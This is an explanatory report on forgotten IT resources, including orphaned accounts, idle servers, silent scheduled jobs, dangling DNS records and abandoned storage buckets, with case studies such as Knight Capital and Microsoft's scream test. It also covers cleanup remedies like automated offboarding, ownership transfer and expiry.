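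HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access* reports that USCIS, FEMA and ICE had all failed to take the steps needed to secure their service accounts. *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a fifth audit in the series, of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. The agency had not secured its privileged accounts or reviewed access each year. The auditors attributed its weaknesses to inadequate policies and shortages of staff, money and time. TSA has since begun monthly reviews.

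### Why OWASP put improper offboarding first

In 2025 OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the top web application security risks, published its first such list for non-human identities, with "improper offboarding" at the top. According to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), the term covers identities that remain after an employee leaves, a service closes or a contract with an outside company ends, and more than half of organisations have no formal process for removing them.

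According to OWASP's *Ranking Criteria*, the ranking is based on how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, how much damage it could do, how widespread it is and how hard it is to detect, so first place doesn't mean that most breaches begin this way. The ranking assumes that the organisation is already vulnerable, that the attacker knows enough to try, and that the damage is the worst that could plausibly follow. The estimate of how widespread a weakness is doesn't account for protective measures.

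Under those rules, it makes sense for a forgotten service account to rank highly. An attacker who has the password can sign in without breaking anything. The account may have an administrator's rights, as Ruth's does, and most companies probably have some accounts like it. The attacker's sign-ins are also hard to spot, because a program was already using the account every night. But a ranking based on the worst case is a poor guide to the typical leftover account, which may open nothing more valuable than an old test database.

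GitGuardian's customer data supports part of OWASP's view. The company checked its customers' secrets against rules based on the OWASP list, and 60% of the problems it flagged were keys that someone should already have replaced or retired. Another 16% were duplicates, and only 5% were secrets that had leaked publicly.

Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* lists three of the incidents OWASP cited, including a 2024 breach at Microsoft and a 2023 breach of the support system at Okta, which provides sign-in services to other businesses. The Okta breach led to an intrusion at Cloudflare, an Okta customer.

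### Two intrusions through forgotten identities

Microsoft disclosed its breach in January 2024 and blamed a Russian state-sponsored group that it calls Midnight Blizzard. In late November 2023 the attackers began trying common passwords on a number of accounts, a technique called password spraying. One password worked on an old test-environment account that didn't require a second proof of identity at sign-in.

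That should have given them little more than test data. But from there they took control of an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's main corporate environment. They used it to create more applications and grant those applications access to staff mailboxes. By the time Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, they had taken emails from senior leaders and members of its security and legal teams.

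The application resembles Ruth's service account in most respects. Somebody created it for a limited purpose and gave it far more access than a test should need, and it kept that access after people stopped paying attention to it. Microsoft could have prevented this route by retiring either the account or the application. It could also have kept both and removed the application's access to the corporate environment, but only if someone knew the access existed.

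The attackers who broke into Okta's support system in October 2023 obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare knew that some of its credentials were at risk and set about replacing them. According to its own account, published the following February, it missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because staff mistakenly believed that nobody was using them.

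In mid-November an attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and later reached its source code. Cloudflare detected the intruder on November 23 and cut off access the next day. It reported no effect on customers' data or systems, but replaced more than 5,000 credentials as a precaution.

Like the NCS and Opexus cases, these two don't establish how often such breaches happen, but they show that a company can leave an old credential in place for opposite reasons. The administrator at the furniture shop keeps Ruth's account because something might still need it. Cloudflare's staff left four credentials in place because they thought nothing needed them, though if that had been true, they could have cancelled all four without breaking anything.

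## What becomes of forgotten servers, scheduled jobs and web addresses?

Unlike a forgotten password, Ruth's servers, nightly job and web address stay active even if nobody touches them.

### Idle servers and the cloud bill

The most useful measurements of idle servers are about ten years old and come from companies' own data centres. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, found that about 30% of nearly 4,000 servers were comatose, meaning they had delivered no information or computing for at least six months. They used records from TSO Logic, a firm whose software shows which machines are doing any work, and left out machines waiting to go into service.

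In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) added seven facilities to the earlier sample and looked separately at virtual machines, many of which can share one physical server. The enlarged sample included more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*.

| Machines | Year | Comatose |
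|---|---|---|
| Physical servers at the five original facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Physical servers at four of those five | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers at the same four, after a clean-up | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers at seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | About 30% |

The share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% after managers who had seen the figures for their own facilities took action. Some comatose servers may have been emergency spares, but these managers would presumably have kept those. Because the share fell by about three-quarters in a year, probably nobody needed most of the comatose servers.

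The percentages are less certain. They describe customers of one software company, and Koomey and Taylor warn against drawing precise conclusions without a much larger sample. In their 2017 paper, they also refer to six months of data, but the 5,760 quarter-hour intervals they count cover only 60 days. If the data cover only 60 days, a server that runs only the quarterly accounts could have looked comatose. The 2015 estimate of 10 million comatose servers worldwide is even weaker, because it applies the 30% from five facilities to a global count of 35 million servers.

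On the other hand, the test misses any server that is still busy with a job nobody needs.

NRDC's *The Case of the Zombie Servers* says unused servers stay on because nobody knows they are unused or nobody wants to risk switching them off. The administrator who found Ruth's service account was in the same position. But a server left on keeps using electricity. In 2012, participants in an industry campaign switched off about 20,000 unused servers and saved 5 megawatts, plus another 4 in cooling and other support, which is 450 watts per server, day and night. An unused server is also unlikely to have the latest security fixes, so it may give an intruder an easy way in.

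A cloud server should be harder to forget, because somebody gets a bill for it every month. Yet respondents to a survey by Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology spending, guessed that 29% of their cloud spending was wasted. According to the news site TechInformed, the 753 respondents were judging how much of their spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms was avoidable or delivered nothing useful.

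Waste in this sense also covers much more than abandoned machines. Flexera's *Cloud cost management isn’t just about cutting waste* lists oversized resources, poor forecasting and unused discounts among the causes. Suppose the furniture shop pays $1,000 a month for cloud services:

- The spring sale server costs $60, and nobody needs it.
- The server for the order system costs $300, and one at half the price would do.
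- The shop pays list price for everything else, and could save $80 by committing to a year's use.

Malcolm could truthfully report that the shop wastes $290, or 29%. But only the $60, or 6% of the bill, pays for a leftover.

The 29% therefore doesn't confirm the older figure of 30% for comatose servers. The first figure is a share of spending and the second is a share of machines, so their closeness is a coincidence. The spending estimate was 30% in 2021, fell for several years and has now risen again, which Flexera attributes to AI workloads. Companies find AI costs hard to forecast, so AI could increase wasted spending without causing anyone to abandon more servers.

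### Scheduled jobs that nobody watches

A scheduled job can keep running after its author leaves. On a Unix server, a program called cron starts with the machine, checks a list of commands every minute and runs any that are due. Each entry in the list gives a time, a command and sometimes an account. It doesn't record why the job exists or who uses the result, so the job continues until someone removes it or something it relies on, such as a password, stops working.

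When that happens, often nobody notices. A person using a program sees the error message when it fails, but cron usually emails a job's output to the account that owns the job, and in Ruth's case that could mean a mailbox that nobody opens. Other systems write the error to a log, which people tend to read only after they suspect a problem.

A job can also go wrong without producing an error. Suppose the web team starts recording refunds in a new table. Ruth's program doesn't read that table, so it copies the sales without the refunds and finishes normally. The finance team still gets a report every morning, but its totals are slightly too high. They would notice a missing report within a day, but they could miss the wrong totals for months. Backups are riskier still, because people may not look at the copies until they have lost the originals.

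Orphaned jobs are hard to count from outside. A job has no bill of its own and no public record, so researchers can't search for it the way GitGuardian searches for leaked keys.

### Knight Capital and the code it left behind

One of the best-documented accidents involving a leftover happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The leftover was dead code, meaning instructions that stay in a program after people stop using them. Although it was not a scheduled job, it shows how a leftover can do nothing for years and then start running when somebody makes an unrelated change.

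*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its Power Peg feature counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, if anyone ran Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

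In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old feature's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from all eight of the router's servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders, no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, so the flag set off Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares. The SEC (2013) later announced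 that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named both the router and the old feature, with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no second check on the installation, no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Any of these safeguards might have prevented or reduced the loss. Still, if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the server that the technician missed would probably have mishandled some orders instead of sending out millions of them.

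Anyone who reviewed the old code in 2011 would have found that it had caused no trouble in eight years. That record was poor evidence that the code was safe, because the danger came from a flag that Knight had not yet reused.

### How a stranger takes over a web address

Now suppose that Ruth had built the spring sale website on a hosting service where customers choose their own site names, and that she chose "spring-sale". She would also have added a record to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, so that an address under the shop's own domain led to that site. A takeover could then go like this:

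1. Malcolm cancels the hosting, and the name "spring-sale" becomes available to other customers.
2. Nobody removes the shop's DNS record. It is now a dangling record, and visitors get an error page.
3. A stranger notices the record, opens an account with the same host and registers "spring-sale".
4. Visitors to the shop's address see the stranger's website, with the shop's domain in the address bar.

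The stranger controls the site without having stolen a password or broken into the shop's systems. That control also lets them get a valid security certificate for the site, so browsers treat the connection as secure. If the shop's main website sets cookies for the whole domain, visitors' browsers will send those to the stranger too, possibly including cookies that keep customers signed in.

A record that points to a numeric address is harder to exploit. Cloud providers usually assign these addresses at random from a large pool, so a stranger has to keep requesting and releasing addresses until the right one comes up.

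In 2016, Liu, Hao and Wang tested how many DNS records a stranger could exploit (*All Your DNS Records Point to Us*). They took the 10,000 most popular domains, 2,700 university domains and 1,700 government domains, and found about 570,000 addresses under them by trying a list of 20,000 likely words. They looked for records that pointed to an expired domain, an abandoned account at one of nine services, or a numeric address they could obtain from Amazon or Microsoft. Repeatedly requesting numeric addresses cost them no more than about seven cents a day at either company.

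They found 467 exploitable records across 277 of the popular domains and 52 university ones. Some owners had rebuilt a website or ended a service and forgotten the record. In a separate sample of main domains, they found start-ups that had closed or changed their names and given up their servers, but still paid to renew the domain. They couldn't tell whether anyone had already exploited these records.

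In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues looked for actual takeovers. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million cloud-hosted addresses, most belonging to large companies, governments, universities and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. Every week they saved each site's front page and sitemap, a file listing its pages.

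After a few months, the researchers noticed that unrelated organisations' addresses were responding again after a period of silence, with similar "under maintenance" notices. The sites showing these notices also held thousands of other pages. They turned features of these pages, such as a misspelling of "coming soon", into search patterns, which they tested on legitimate sites to rule out false alarms. They found 20,904 hijacks across 12 cloud platforms, and a third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days.

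None of the hijackers had taken over an IP address, although earlier research had concentrated on that risk and one study had counted more than 700,000 domains that pointed to unclaimed ones. The hijackers took over resources they could claim by typing in a name, which is cheaper and doesn't depend on luck. So the number of dangling records is a poor guide to how many of them attackers will use.

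About 75% of the detected abuse was search spam, in which hijackers filled a respected organisation's web address with pages they wanted search engines to rank highly. The study's method is best at finding this kind of abuse, because thousands of similar pages are easier to spot than one fake sign-in page aimed at a few employees. The true number of hijacks is therefore probably higher, and search spam's share of them may be lower.

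The 20,904 hijacks amount to about 0.7% of the addresses on the final list, but they affected 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The share of companies is much higher because a large company has many addresses and can be affected if it forgets just one.

The newest study, Silent Push's *Danglegeddon* (2026), examined 12,500 domains belonging to organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws. It found 16,000 dangling addresses under them and automated the takeover of 4,000, or 25%. Another 7,000 needed further checks. Safeguards at the hosting companies prevented the takeover of the remaining 5,000, or 31%.

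It isn't clear whether these groups overlap. They add up to exactly 16,000, which suggests that they are separate, but one passage counts the 5,000 as part of the 7,000. If that passage is right, 2,000 of the 7,000 are still uncertain, and another 5,000 have no stated outcome.

Liu and colleagues describe one such safeguard. Before a host connects a site to a customer's domain, it asks the customer to add a random code to the domain's DNS records. The stranger in our example couldn't do that, so the shop's dangling record would lead only to an error page. In 2016, the email services they examined asked for this proof, but most of the others didn't.

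We can't use the 467 records from 2016 and the 4,000 from 2026 to measure growth, because the studies covered different organisations and hosts. Silent Push does show that finding dangling records has become easy. Its researchers had a working takeover program within hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the company sells a service that finds these records, and its warning that drug companies could lose hundreds of billions is speculation about what might follow a takeover. It also acknowledges that a hijacked address isn't itself an intrusion, and that an attacker could go further only if the organisation had made other mistakes.

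### Storage that other people still rely on

Malcolm can fix a dangling record by deleting it, because the record belongs to the shop, but the references that cause trouble with abandoned storage may be on other people's computers.

Amazon's cloud stores files in "buckets", and each bucket's name is part of the address for downloading its files. When a customer deletes a bucket, somebody else can register its name. Starting in November 2024, the security company watchTowr searched for references to deleted buckets that governments, large companies and major software projects seemed to have used. In *8 Million Requests Later*, watchTowr reports that it registered about 150 of the names for a little over $400 in total. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests for files, including some from government and military networks, banks and Fortune 500 companies.

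Many of the requests came from programs running unattended, such as Mac applications checking for updates and systems trying to fetch a complete virtual machine. They resemble Ruth's job after a silent failure, because every request would have ended in an error until watchTowr registered the names, and evidently nobody had corrected the address. In *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, the security writer Bruce Schneier comments that the projects presumably don't know the buckets have been abandoned. He calls the potential attack much more extensive than the one on SolarWinds, a software supplier whose updates hackers had tampered with.

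The danger depended on what the requesting program would have done with a malicious file. Some Linux servers were looking for antivirus updates in a bucket that the antivirus company appeared to have given up. Their update tools would have rejected a forgery because they check each package for a valid digital signature. Other requests were for configuration settings and seemed to come from newly started VPN devices, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside. An attacker who owned the bucket receiving those requests could have taken full control of the devices.

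watchTowr only logged the requests, so nobody knows how many systems would have accepted a harmful file. The 8 million is also not a count of computers, because an update program may check again every few hours. And the researchers registered names that looked interesting, so a typical abandoned bucket probably gets much less traffic. Amazon has since taken over the roughly 150 names so that nobody else can claim them.

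One of the links was in a 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It pointed to a software fix in a bucket that no longer existed. Until CISA removed the link, anyone could have registered the bucket's name and supplied a different file to people following official advice.

NCS itself lost the servers when it left a former employee with access, but this kind of neglect can also harm outsiders. The reader of the CISA notice had no connection to whoever abandoned the bucket and no way of knowing that it had changed hands. In Knight's accident, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% in price while Knight's unintended trades made up over half the volume, and some investors got worse prices as a result. At the furniture shop, a customer could lose money by typing her card number into a page at the old sale address, and Malcolm might not find out until she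 calls to ask about her order.

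## Why does cleanup keep failing, and which remedies have helped?

Deleting an old server takes a few minutes, but leftovers last for years because nobody reports that they are no longer needed, nobody is responsible for them, the person who finds one is afraid of breaking something, or there is no deadline for deciding whether to delete them. Organisations have tried different remedies for each cause, and a few have published results.

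### When nobody reports that someone has stopped work

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, removes a departing employee's access automatically when its personnel system shows that the person no longer works there. Many people stop work before their official status changes, often because they are using up leave before they retire. Until it changes, their access is removed only if a manager asks an administrator to do it by hand.

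The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Management Decision* (2019) covers 153 such people, out of 723 who left in 2018. The auditors allowed TVA seven days after each person's last day of work to remove access to its computer systems and buildings. TVA missed that limit for 68 people, and 20 of them kept some access for more than 90 days. Six of the 68 had left on bad terms, including two who kept some access for more than 90 days.

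The audit found that TVA's policies gave managers no guidance on what to do when someone stopped work. MeriTalk attributes the delays more broadly to TVA having no way to communicate that someone had stopped. But a manager who thought of it could have asked for the access to be removed, and TVA's policy on building access listed "extended absence" as a reason for doing so. The auditors recommended written guidance and regular checks, and TVA agreed to both.

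Guidance is easy to issue, but it relies on managers remembering to send a message that doesn't benefit them. The Department of Homeland Security's identity cards had the same problem. According to The Intercept's *Department of Homeland Security Can’t Even Secure Its Buildings*, auditors blamed late revocations on the lack of an adequate way to ensure that managers promptly told security staff about departures.

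A more reliable remedy is to have the personnel record trigger account removal, without waiting for a manager's message. Employers have a strong reason to keep that record accurate, because otherwise they would keep paying people who have left. The automatic backup controls that closed most of FEMA's late accounts worked roughly this way.

But a personnel trigger can only close accounts in systems that receive it. Jamison reports that CBP's access management system didn't cover every application. The agency has about 100 major applications, according to FedScoop. If ten of them were outside the system, each departure could still require ten manual removals, each again dependent on a message. Connecting an old application can require its own project, so the ones left out are likely to be the oldest and least familiar. A trigger also can't close accounts that were never in the personnel record,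 such as the service account behind Ruth's nightly job. And it makes mistakes in the record more serious, because a clerical error could lock a working employee out of everything at once.

Even a well-designed system fails if staff have a reason to avoid it. After the earlier card audits, Homeland Security built software to track which cards were active. Some officials told the auditors that they left the revocation date blank after cancelling a card, because entering dates made the reports so large that the system slowed down. So the auditors couldn't tell which cards the department had revoked.

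### When nobody is responsible

TVA's auditors also examined one of its control systems, according to FCW's *New report points to cyber risks in TVA control systems* (2022). They found that the system had no clear owner and warned that this could mean nobody was maintaining its security controls. The system was running software versions with known weaknesses. TVA promised to update the software and clarify who owned the system.

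The simplest remedy is to transfer ownership before the owner leaves. Someone lists everything in Ruth's name, and for each item a named colleague either accepts it or agrees that it can be deleted. For the nightly job, the colleague would need to know what it does, who reads the result, which password it uses and when it will no longer be needed. This takes a few hours of two people's time, in a week when Ruth is trying to finish everything else.

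A hurried transfer can produce an owner in name only. If the system assigns all of Ruth's items to Malcolm on her last day, each has an owner in the records, but Malcolm knows no more about them than before. Some companies make a team the owner instead, so that one departure doesn't leave items without an owner, though each member may then assume a colleague is looking after them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of leftover items before and after an organisation adopted ownership transfers, so the case for them rests on common sense.

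Transfers also come too late for things whose owners left years ago. Google faced this problem with its own cloud projects, which are containers that group related servers, data and permissions. *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021), by two Google product managers, explains that the company quickly found some abandoned projects but had trouble dealing with them. It was hard to tell an abandoned project from one that was meant to have little activity, such as one used only to hold a sign-in token, and deleting the wrong one could permanently destroy data.

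Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a Google tool that looks at both a project's activity and its ownership. The tool recommends deletion when a project has had little use in the past 30 days and nobody has used its sign-in tokens for 180 days. It recommends a new owner when a project is busy but all its owners have left the company or done nothing on it for 90 days.

The furniture shop needs this distinction to delete the server for the spring sale but keep Ruth's nightly job. However, in an organisation with more than 50 projects, "little use" means roughly the bottom tenth compared with the others. A job that works for five minutes a night could easily fall into that group, and the tool might then recommend deleting it. Because the test is relative, a company that needs all of its 1,000 projects would still have about 100 in the bottom tenth, as would a company of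 the same size that had abandoned 400. The rule about sign-in tokens would spare some of the first company's projects, but neither company could tell from the number of recommendations how many leftovers it has.

Evidence from customers is encouraging but limited. The French sporting goods retailer Decathlon deleted its first 775 projects and "no one complained!", its cloud security officer said. Google published that remark in the tool's launch announcement and presumably chose customers who were pleased. In GCP Podcast's *Active Assist and Resource Lifecycle Management with Sharon Fang and Michael Sudakovitch*, an engineer at Uber said the company had first tried to identify idle projects from its own activity logs, which was expensive and sometimes flagged projects that were in use. With Google's tool, Uber had only a handful of false alarms, such as a project that someone used about once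 a year.

A tool that looks at the past 30 days will nearly always miss a yearly task. Administrators can extend the period to up to 365 days, but then a project that nobody needs has to sit idle for a year before the tool flags it. Google also reduces the harm from a mistaken deletion. Everything in a deleted project stops at once, but the customer has 30 days to restore the project and most of its data.

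### Why an administrator leaves an unknown server alone

In August 2015, Alan McKinnon described the problem on a mailing list for users of Gentoo, a version of Linux. He wrote that his team should in principle test its old servers every six months by switching them off. But this was "a yes/destroy test" and nobody wanted to decide, so they waited for something like a power cut to settle the matter. Someone replied with the example of a company that moves all but 2,000 of 10 million records to a new database. For some reason it can't move the rest, so it keeps the old server on in case anyone ever wants them.

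Large agencies have the same fear. USCIS, FEMA and ICE did not apply some required security settings and updates because they worried about disrupting operations, according to HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information*. Removing old accounts is a different task, but it involves the same choice between immediate harm from acting and uncertain harm from waiting.

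A sensible employee may leave a server running even when the company would gain by deleting it. Suppose the furniture shop's administrator finds an unlabeled server that costs $100 a month. He thinks there is a 95% chance that nobody needs it. If he deletes it and somebody does need it, the shop will lose $10,000 in missed orders and repairs. He will also be blamed, which he would pay $2,000 to avoid.

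He could instead switch the server off for a month and delete it only if nobody complains. If someone needs it, they have a nine in ten chance of noticing within the month. If they notice, the shop loses $500 before he turns it back on, and he has an awkward conversation that he would pay $100 to avoid. If they don't, he deletes the server and the shop suffers the full damage. The table gives the average results over the first year. It assumes that the server still costs $100 during the month it is off, and it counts a saving only when nobody needed the server.

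| | Leave it running | Delete it now | Switch it off for a month, then delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's saving | $0 | $1,140 | $1,045 |
| Shop's loss from outages | $0 | $500 | $72.50 |
| Shop's net gain | $0 | $640 | $972.50 |
| Administrator's cost in blame | $0 | $100 | $14.50 |

The shop does best if he switches the server off first, and it would gain even if he deleted it today. But the administrator receives none of the saving. His best choice is to leave the server alone, and that remains true however small the risk. If p is the chance that somebody needs the server, B is the cost of the blame and b is his personal reward for removing it, he gains from deleting it only when:

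b > p × B

When b is zero, no amount of investigation is enough. Searching the logs might cut p from 5% to 1%, but it can't bring p to zero, and it takes up an afternoon.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that an intruder gets in through the old server. Including it would make deletion more attractive to the shop but not to him, because few people would blame him for a break-in through a server someone else set up.

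His employer can change this by raising b or lowering B. It would have to pass on about 9% of its expected saving to make deletion worthwhile for him, or less than 2% if he switched the server off first as a test. Few companies pay bonuses for deleting servers, but a manager can get much the same effect by requiring that test for every idle machine, because any interruption would then result from the policy rather than one person's mistake.

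### Switching it off and waiting for complaints

Administrators call this a scream test, because they find out who needs a machine by listening for complaints. The fullest published account is Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015), which describes a programme inside the company's own IT department. Monitoring software sorted servers into five groups by how busy they were, from "frozen" to "on fire". The team then took the idle ones through four stages, usually of a week each:

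1. Anyone who signs in sees a message asking them to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarts every four hours.
3. All its services stop, so nobody can use it.
4. The team asks for permission to retire it.

The order matters because the early stages bother people without destroying anything. The team could also return a server to normal operation very quickly. It exempted machines that were idle for a known reason, such as backups waiting to take over after a disaster.

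In seven months, the team put 15,000 servers through this process and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. It retired 7,000 servers, moved more than 6,000 to Microsoft's cloud and estimated the savings at over $30 million a year. When the team had only asked owners whether they needed a server, owners usually said yes. People seem to say yes because it takes no effort, but they have to make some effort to rescue a server that keeps restarting.

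Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) looks back at the exercise ten years later. The company's engineers had expected to find few unused machines, but about 15% were unused. They often hadn't known who owned a server, and the programme left them with better ownership records and fewer machines.

Both accounts come from Microsoft, which sells cloud services and was promoting a move to the cloud. The counts of retired servers are probably reliable, but Microsoft doesn't report how many interruptions affected something important. The savings are harder to interpret. Microsoft (2017) reported a 38% cut in its cloud spending, but the programme included finding underused machines and making better use of the rest, so we can't tell from that figure how much was saved by turning off unused servers.

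A scream test finds only the needs that arise while the machine is off. The finance team would miss Ruth's nightly report the next morning. But if the server prepares the annual tax return, nobody will complain during a test in June. Nobody will complain during a test of a backup server either, unless someone loses a file that month. Microsoft's *Optimize cost after migration* warns that live systems may still depend on machines that people presume are retired, and advises treating a shutdown as carefully as maintenance and planning a period for testing. An administrator can reduce the remaining risk by keeping a copy of the server's disk for a year after deleting the server, which usually costs much less than keeping the server.

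The same test works on a key or service account that an administrator can disable without deleting. The administrator who was afraid to delete Ruth's service account could disable it on a Tuesday morning, when his colleagues are at their desks, and enable it again when the stock report fails.

### Giving everything an end date

With all of these remedies, a leftover stays until somebody acts, whereas expiry ends access on a set date unless somebody renews it.

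Website certificates are the largest working example. A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of an address, and every certificate has an end date. Certificate issuers and browser companies agree on how long a certificate may last. The limit was once 60 months and had fallen to 398 days by 2025. In April 2025 they voted to cut it to 47 days in stages, as CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records. All four browser companies that voted were in favour, as were 25 of the 30 issuers, and the other five issuers abstained.

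Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the full schedule. The last column of the table is calculated from it.

| Certificates issued from | Longest life | Fewest renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued. Over time, it becomes more likely that the domain has changed hands or that someone else has a copy of the key. The issuer can revoke the certificate when that happens, but someone has to report the problem, the issuer has to act on it, and each visitor's browser has to be able to look up the result. The ballot notes that issuers don't always revoke groups of certificates by the deadline the rules set. Expiry needs only a browser that checks the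 date, and the ballot calls it "incredibly reliable".

Expiry also limits how long a leftover can last. If the furniture shop gave up a domain the day after renewing its certificate, the old certificate could work for about 13 months under the old limit, but for less than seven weeks under the 2029 limit. Many of the leaked keys that GitGuardian tested had no such limit, and most of the keys found in 2022 still worked in 2026.

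The drawback is that things people need expire too. At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services. Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage* traces the failure to software from the equipment maker Ericsson, and iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that a certificate in the software had expired. About 32 million people in the UK lost service, including customers of smaller companies that use O2's network.

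In January 2026 an expired certificate stopped Logitech's mouse and keyboard software from starting on Mac computers. The failure also affected the software's updater, so customers had to find and install the repair themselves, according to SecurityBrief's *Logitech issues manual macOS patches after apps fail* (2026). Logitech had last renewed the certificate five years earlier, according to PC Gamer's *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down*. Five years is a bad interval for a task that somebody has to remember, because the person who last did it may have left and nobody does it often enough to build a routine.

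Neither of those was a website certificate, so the new limits wouldn't have applied to them. Website certificates cause outages as well, but the available figures come from DigiCert, which sells certificates. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises DigiCert's survey, which found that 34% of companies had suffered an outage because of an expired certificate. Nearly a quarter of respondents said their worst certificate incident had cost more than $250,000.

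The survey also found that 40% of companies had downtime from mismanaged certificates, and that nearly three-quarters had at least five hours of downtime from certificate problems in the past year. Both figures can't be true of the same group of companies unless the two questions defined certificate problems quite differently. DigiCert sells software that renews certificates automatically, so it benefits from alarming results. Still, the survey supports the modest conclusion that missed renewals are a common cause of outages.

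Shorter certificate lifetimes could make such outages more or less frequent. Companies will have to renew more than eight times as often. They will also have to prove that they control a domain up to 40 times as often, because an issuer will be able to rely on an earlier check for only 10 days, down from 398. An administrator who relies on a calendar reminder will have many more chances to forget. But renewing by hand every six weeks is tedious, so most companies will presumably automate it, which would make missed renewals less likely. The 200-day limit began only in March 2026, so it is too early to know which effect is larger. Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* shows one university already working to it.

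Automatic renewal can also keep unused resources from ever expiring. If Ruth had set up the spring sale server to renew its own certificate, it would keep doing so long after the sale, and the end date would never remove anything. Expiry removes leftovers only if renewal depends on whether they are still needed. For example, a contractor's account can expire with the contract, and a service account can expire every year unless its owner confirms what it is for.

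USCIS required yearly reviews of service accounts but let an account keep working if nobody reviewed it. If unreviewed accounts had expired instead, every overdue one would have stopped working, along with any program that still relied on it. An organisation that adopts expiry accepts some of these failures, so it needs to send warnings and make late renewal easy.

Confirmation also takes time. If the furniture shop has 200 keys and tokens and each takes ten minutes to check, a yearly review takes about 33 hours, and quarterly reviews take about 133 hours a year. People with that many checks to do may start approving everything without looking, and the reviews would then take time without removing anything.

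### Marking, notifying and deleting

Netflix combined an end date with a warning. Its program Janitor Monkey, released to the public in 2013, searched the company's cloud accounts for resources that broke a set of rules, such as a storage disk that no server had used for a month. It set a deletion date for each one and emailed the owner, by default two working days beforehand. The program then deleted the resource unless the owner had exempted it.

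The last step is the important one because Netflix's system removes a server when its owner doesn't answer. If a manager just emailed Malcolm to ask whether he still needs the sale server, he might never answer, and the server would stay. Netflix's approach removes much of the administrator's problem from the calculation above, because the owner has had a chance to object and the administrator only has to follow a rule.

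These warnings fail when the owner's email address is out of date. If the server running Ruth's nightly job matched a rule, the warning would go to her old mailbox, where nobody would read it, and the server would be deleted two working days later. Netflix let companies send warnings to a default address such as a team's mailing list, but messages to a whole team are easy to ignore, as Knight Capital found with its 97 emails. Owners on holiday could also miss the warning, since most holidays last longer than two working days. And if Microsoft's experience is typical, owners who do read the warning will exempt things they don't need, so exemptions should have an end date too.

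Netflix reported that Janitor Monkey had deleted more than 5,000 items in a year. We can't tell whether the total number of leftovers fell, because we don't know how many there were at the start or how many new ones appeared. We also can't tell from the figure how many of the deletions were mistakes.

Automatic cleanup without warning caused a well-known dispute in 2016. Most Linux computers use a program called systemd to start and manage other programs. That May, its developers released a version that, by default, ended all the programs left in a user's session at logout. They wanted to clear away programs that had failed to close properly, and they argued that a computer shouldn't normally keep running code for someone who has logged out.

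But many people left programs running on purpose. A researcher might start an overnight calculation on a remote computer, log out and collect the result in the morning. Tools such as screen and tmux exist largely to make this possible. Under the new default, logging out would end the calculation. Users could prevent this by turning on a setting called lingering and starting the work in a particular way. By default, the new version let them turn on lingering without an administrator's help, but someone who hadn't heard about the change could lose a night's work. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, restored the old behaviour as its default, while systemd's developers kept the new default.

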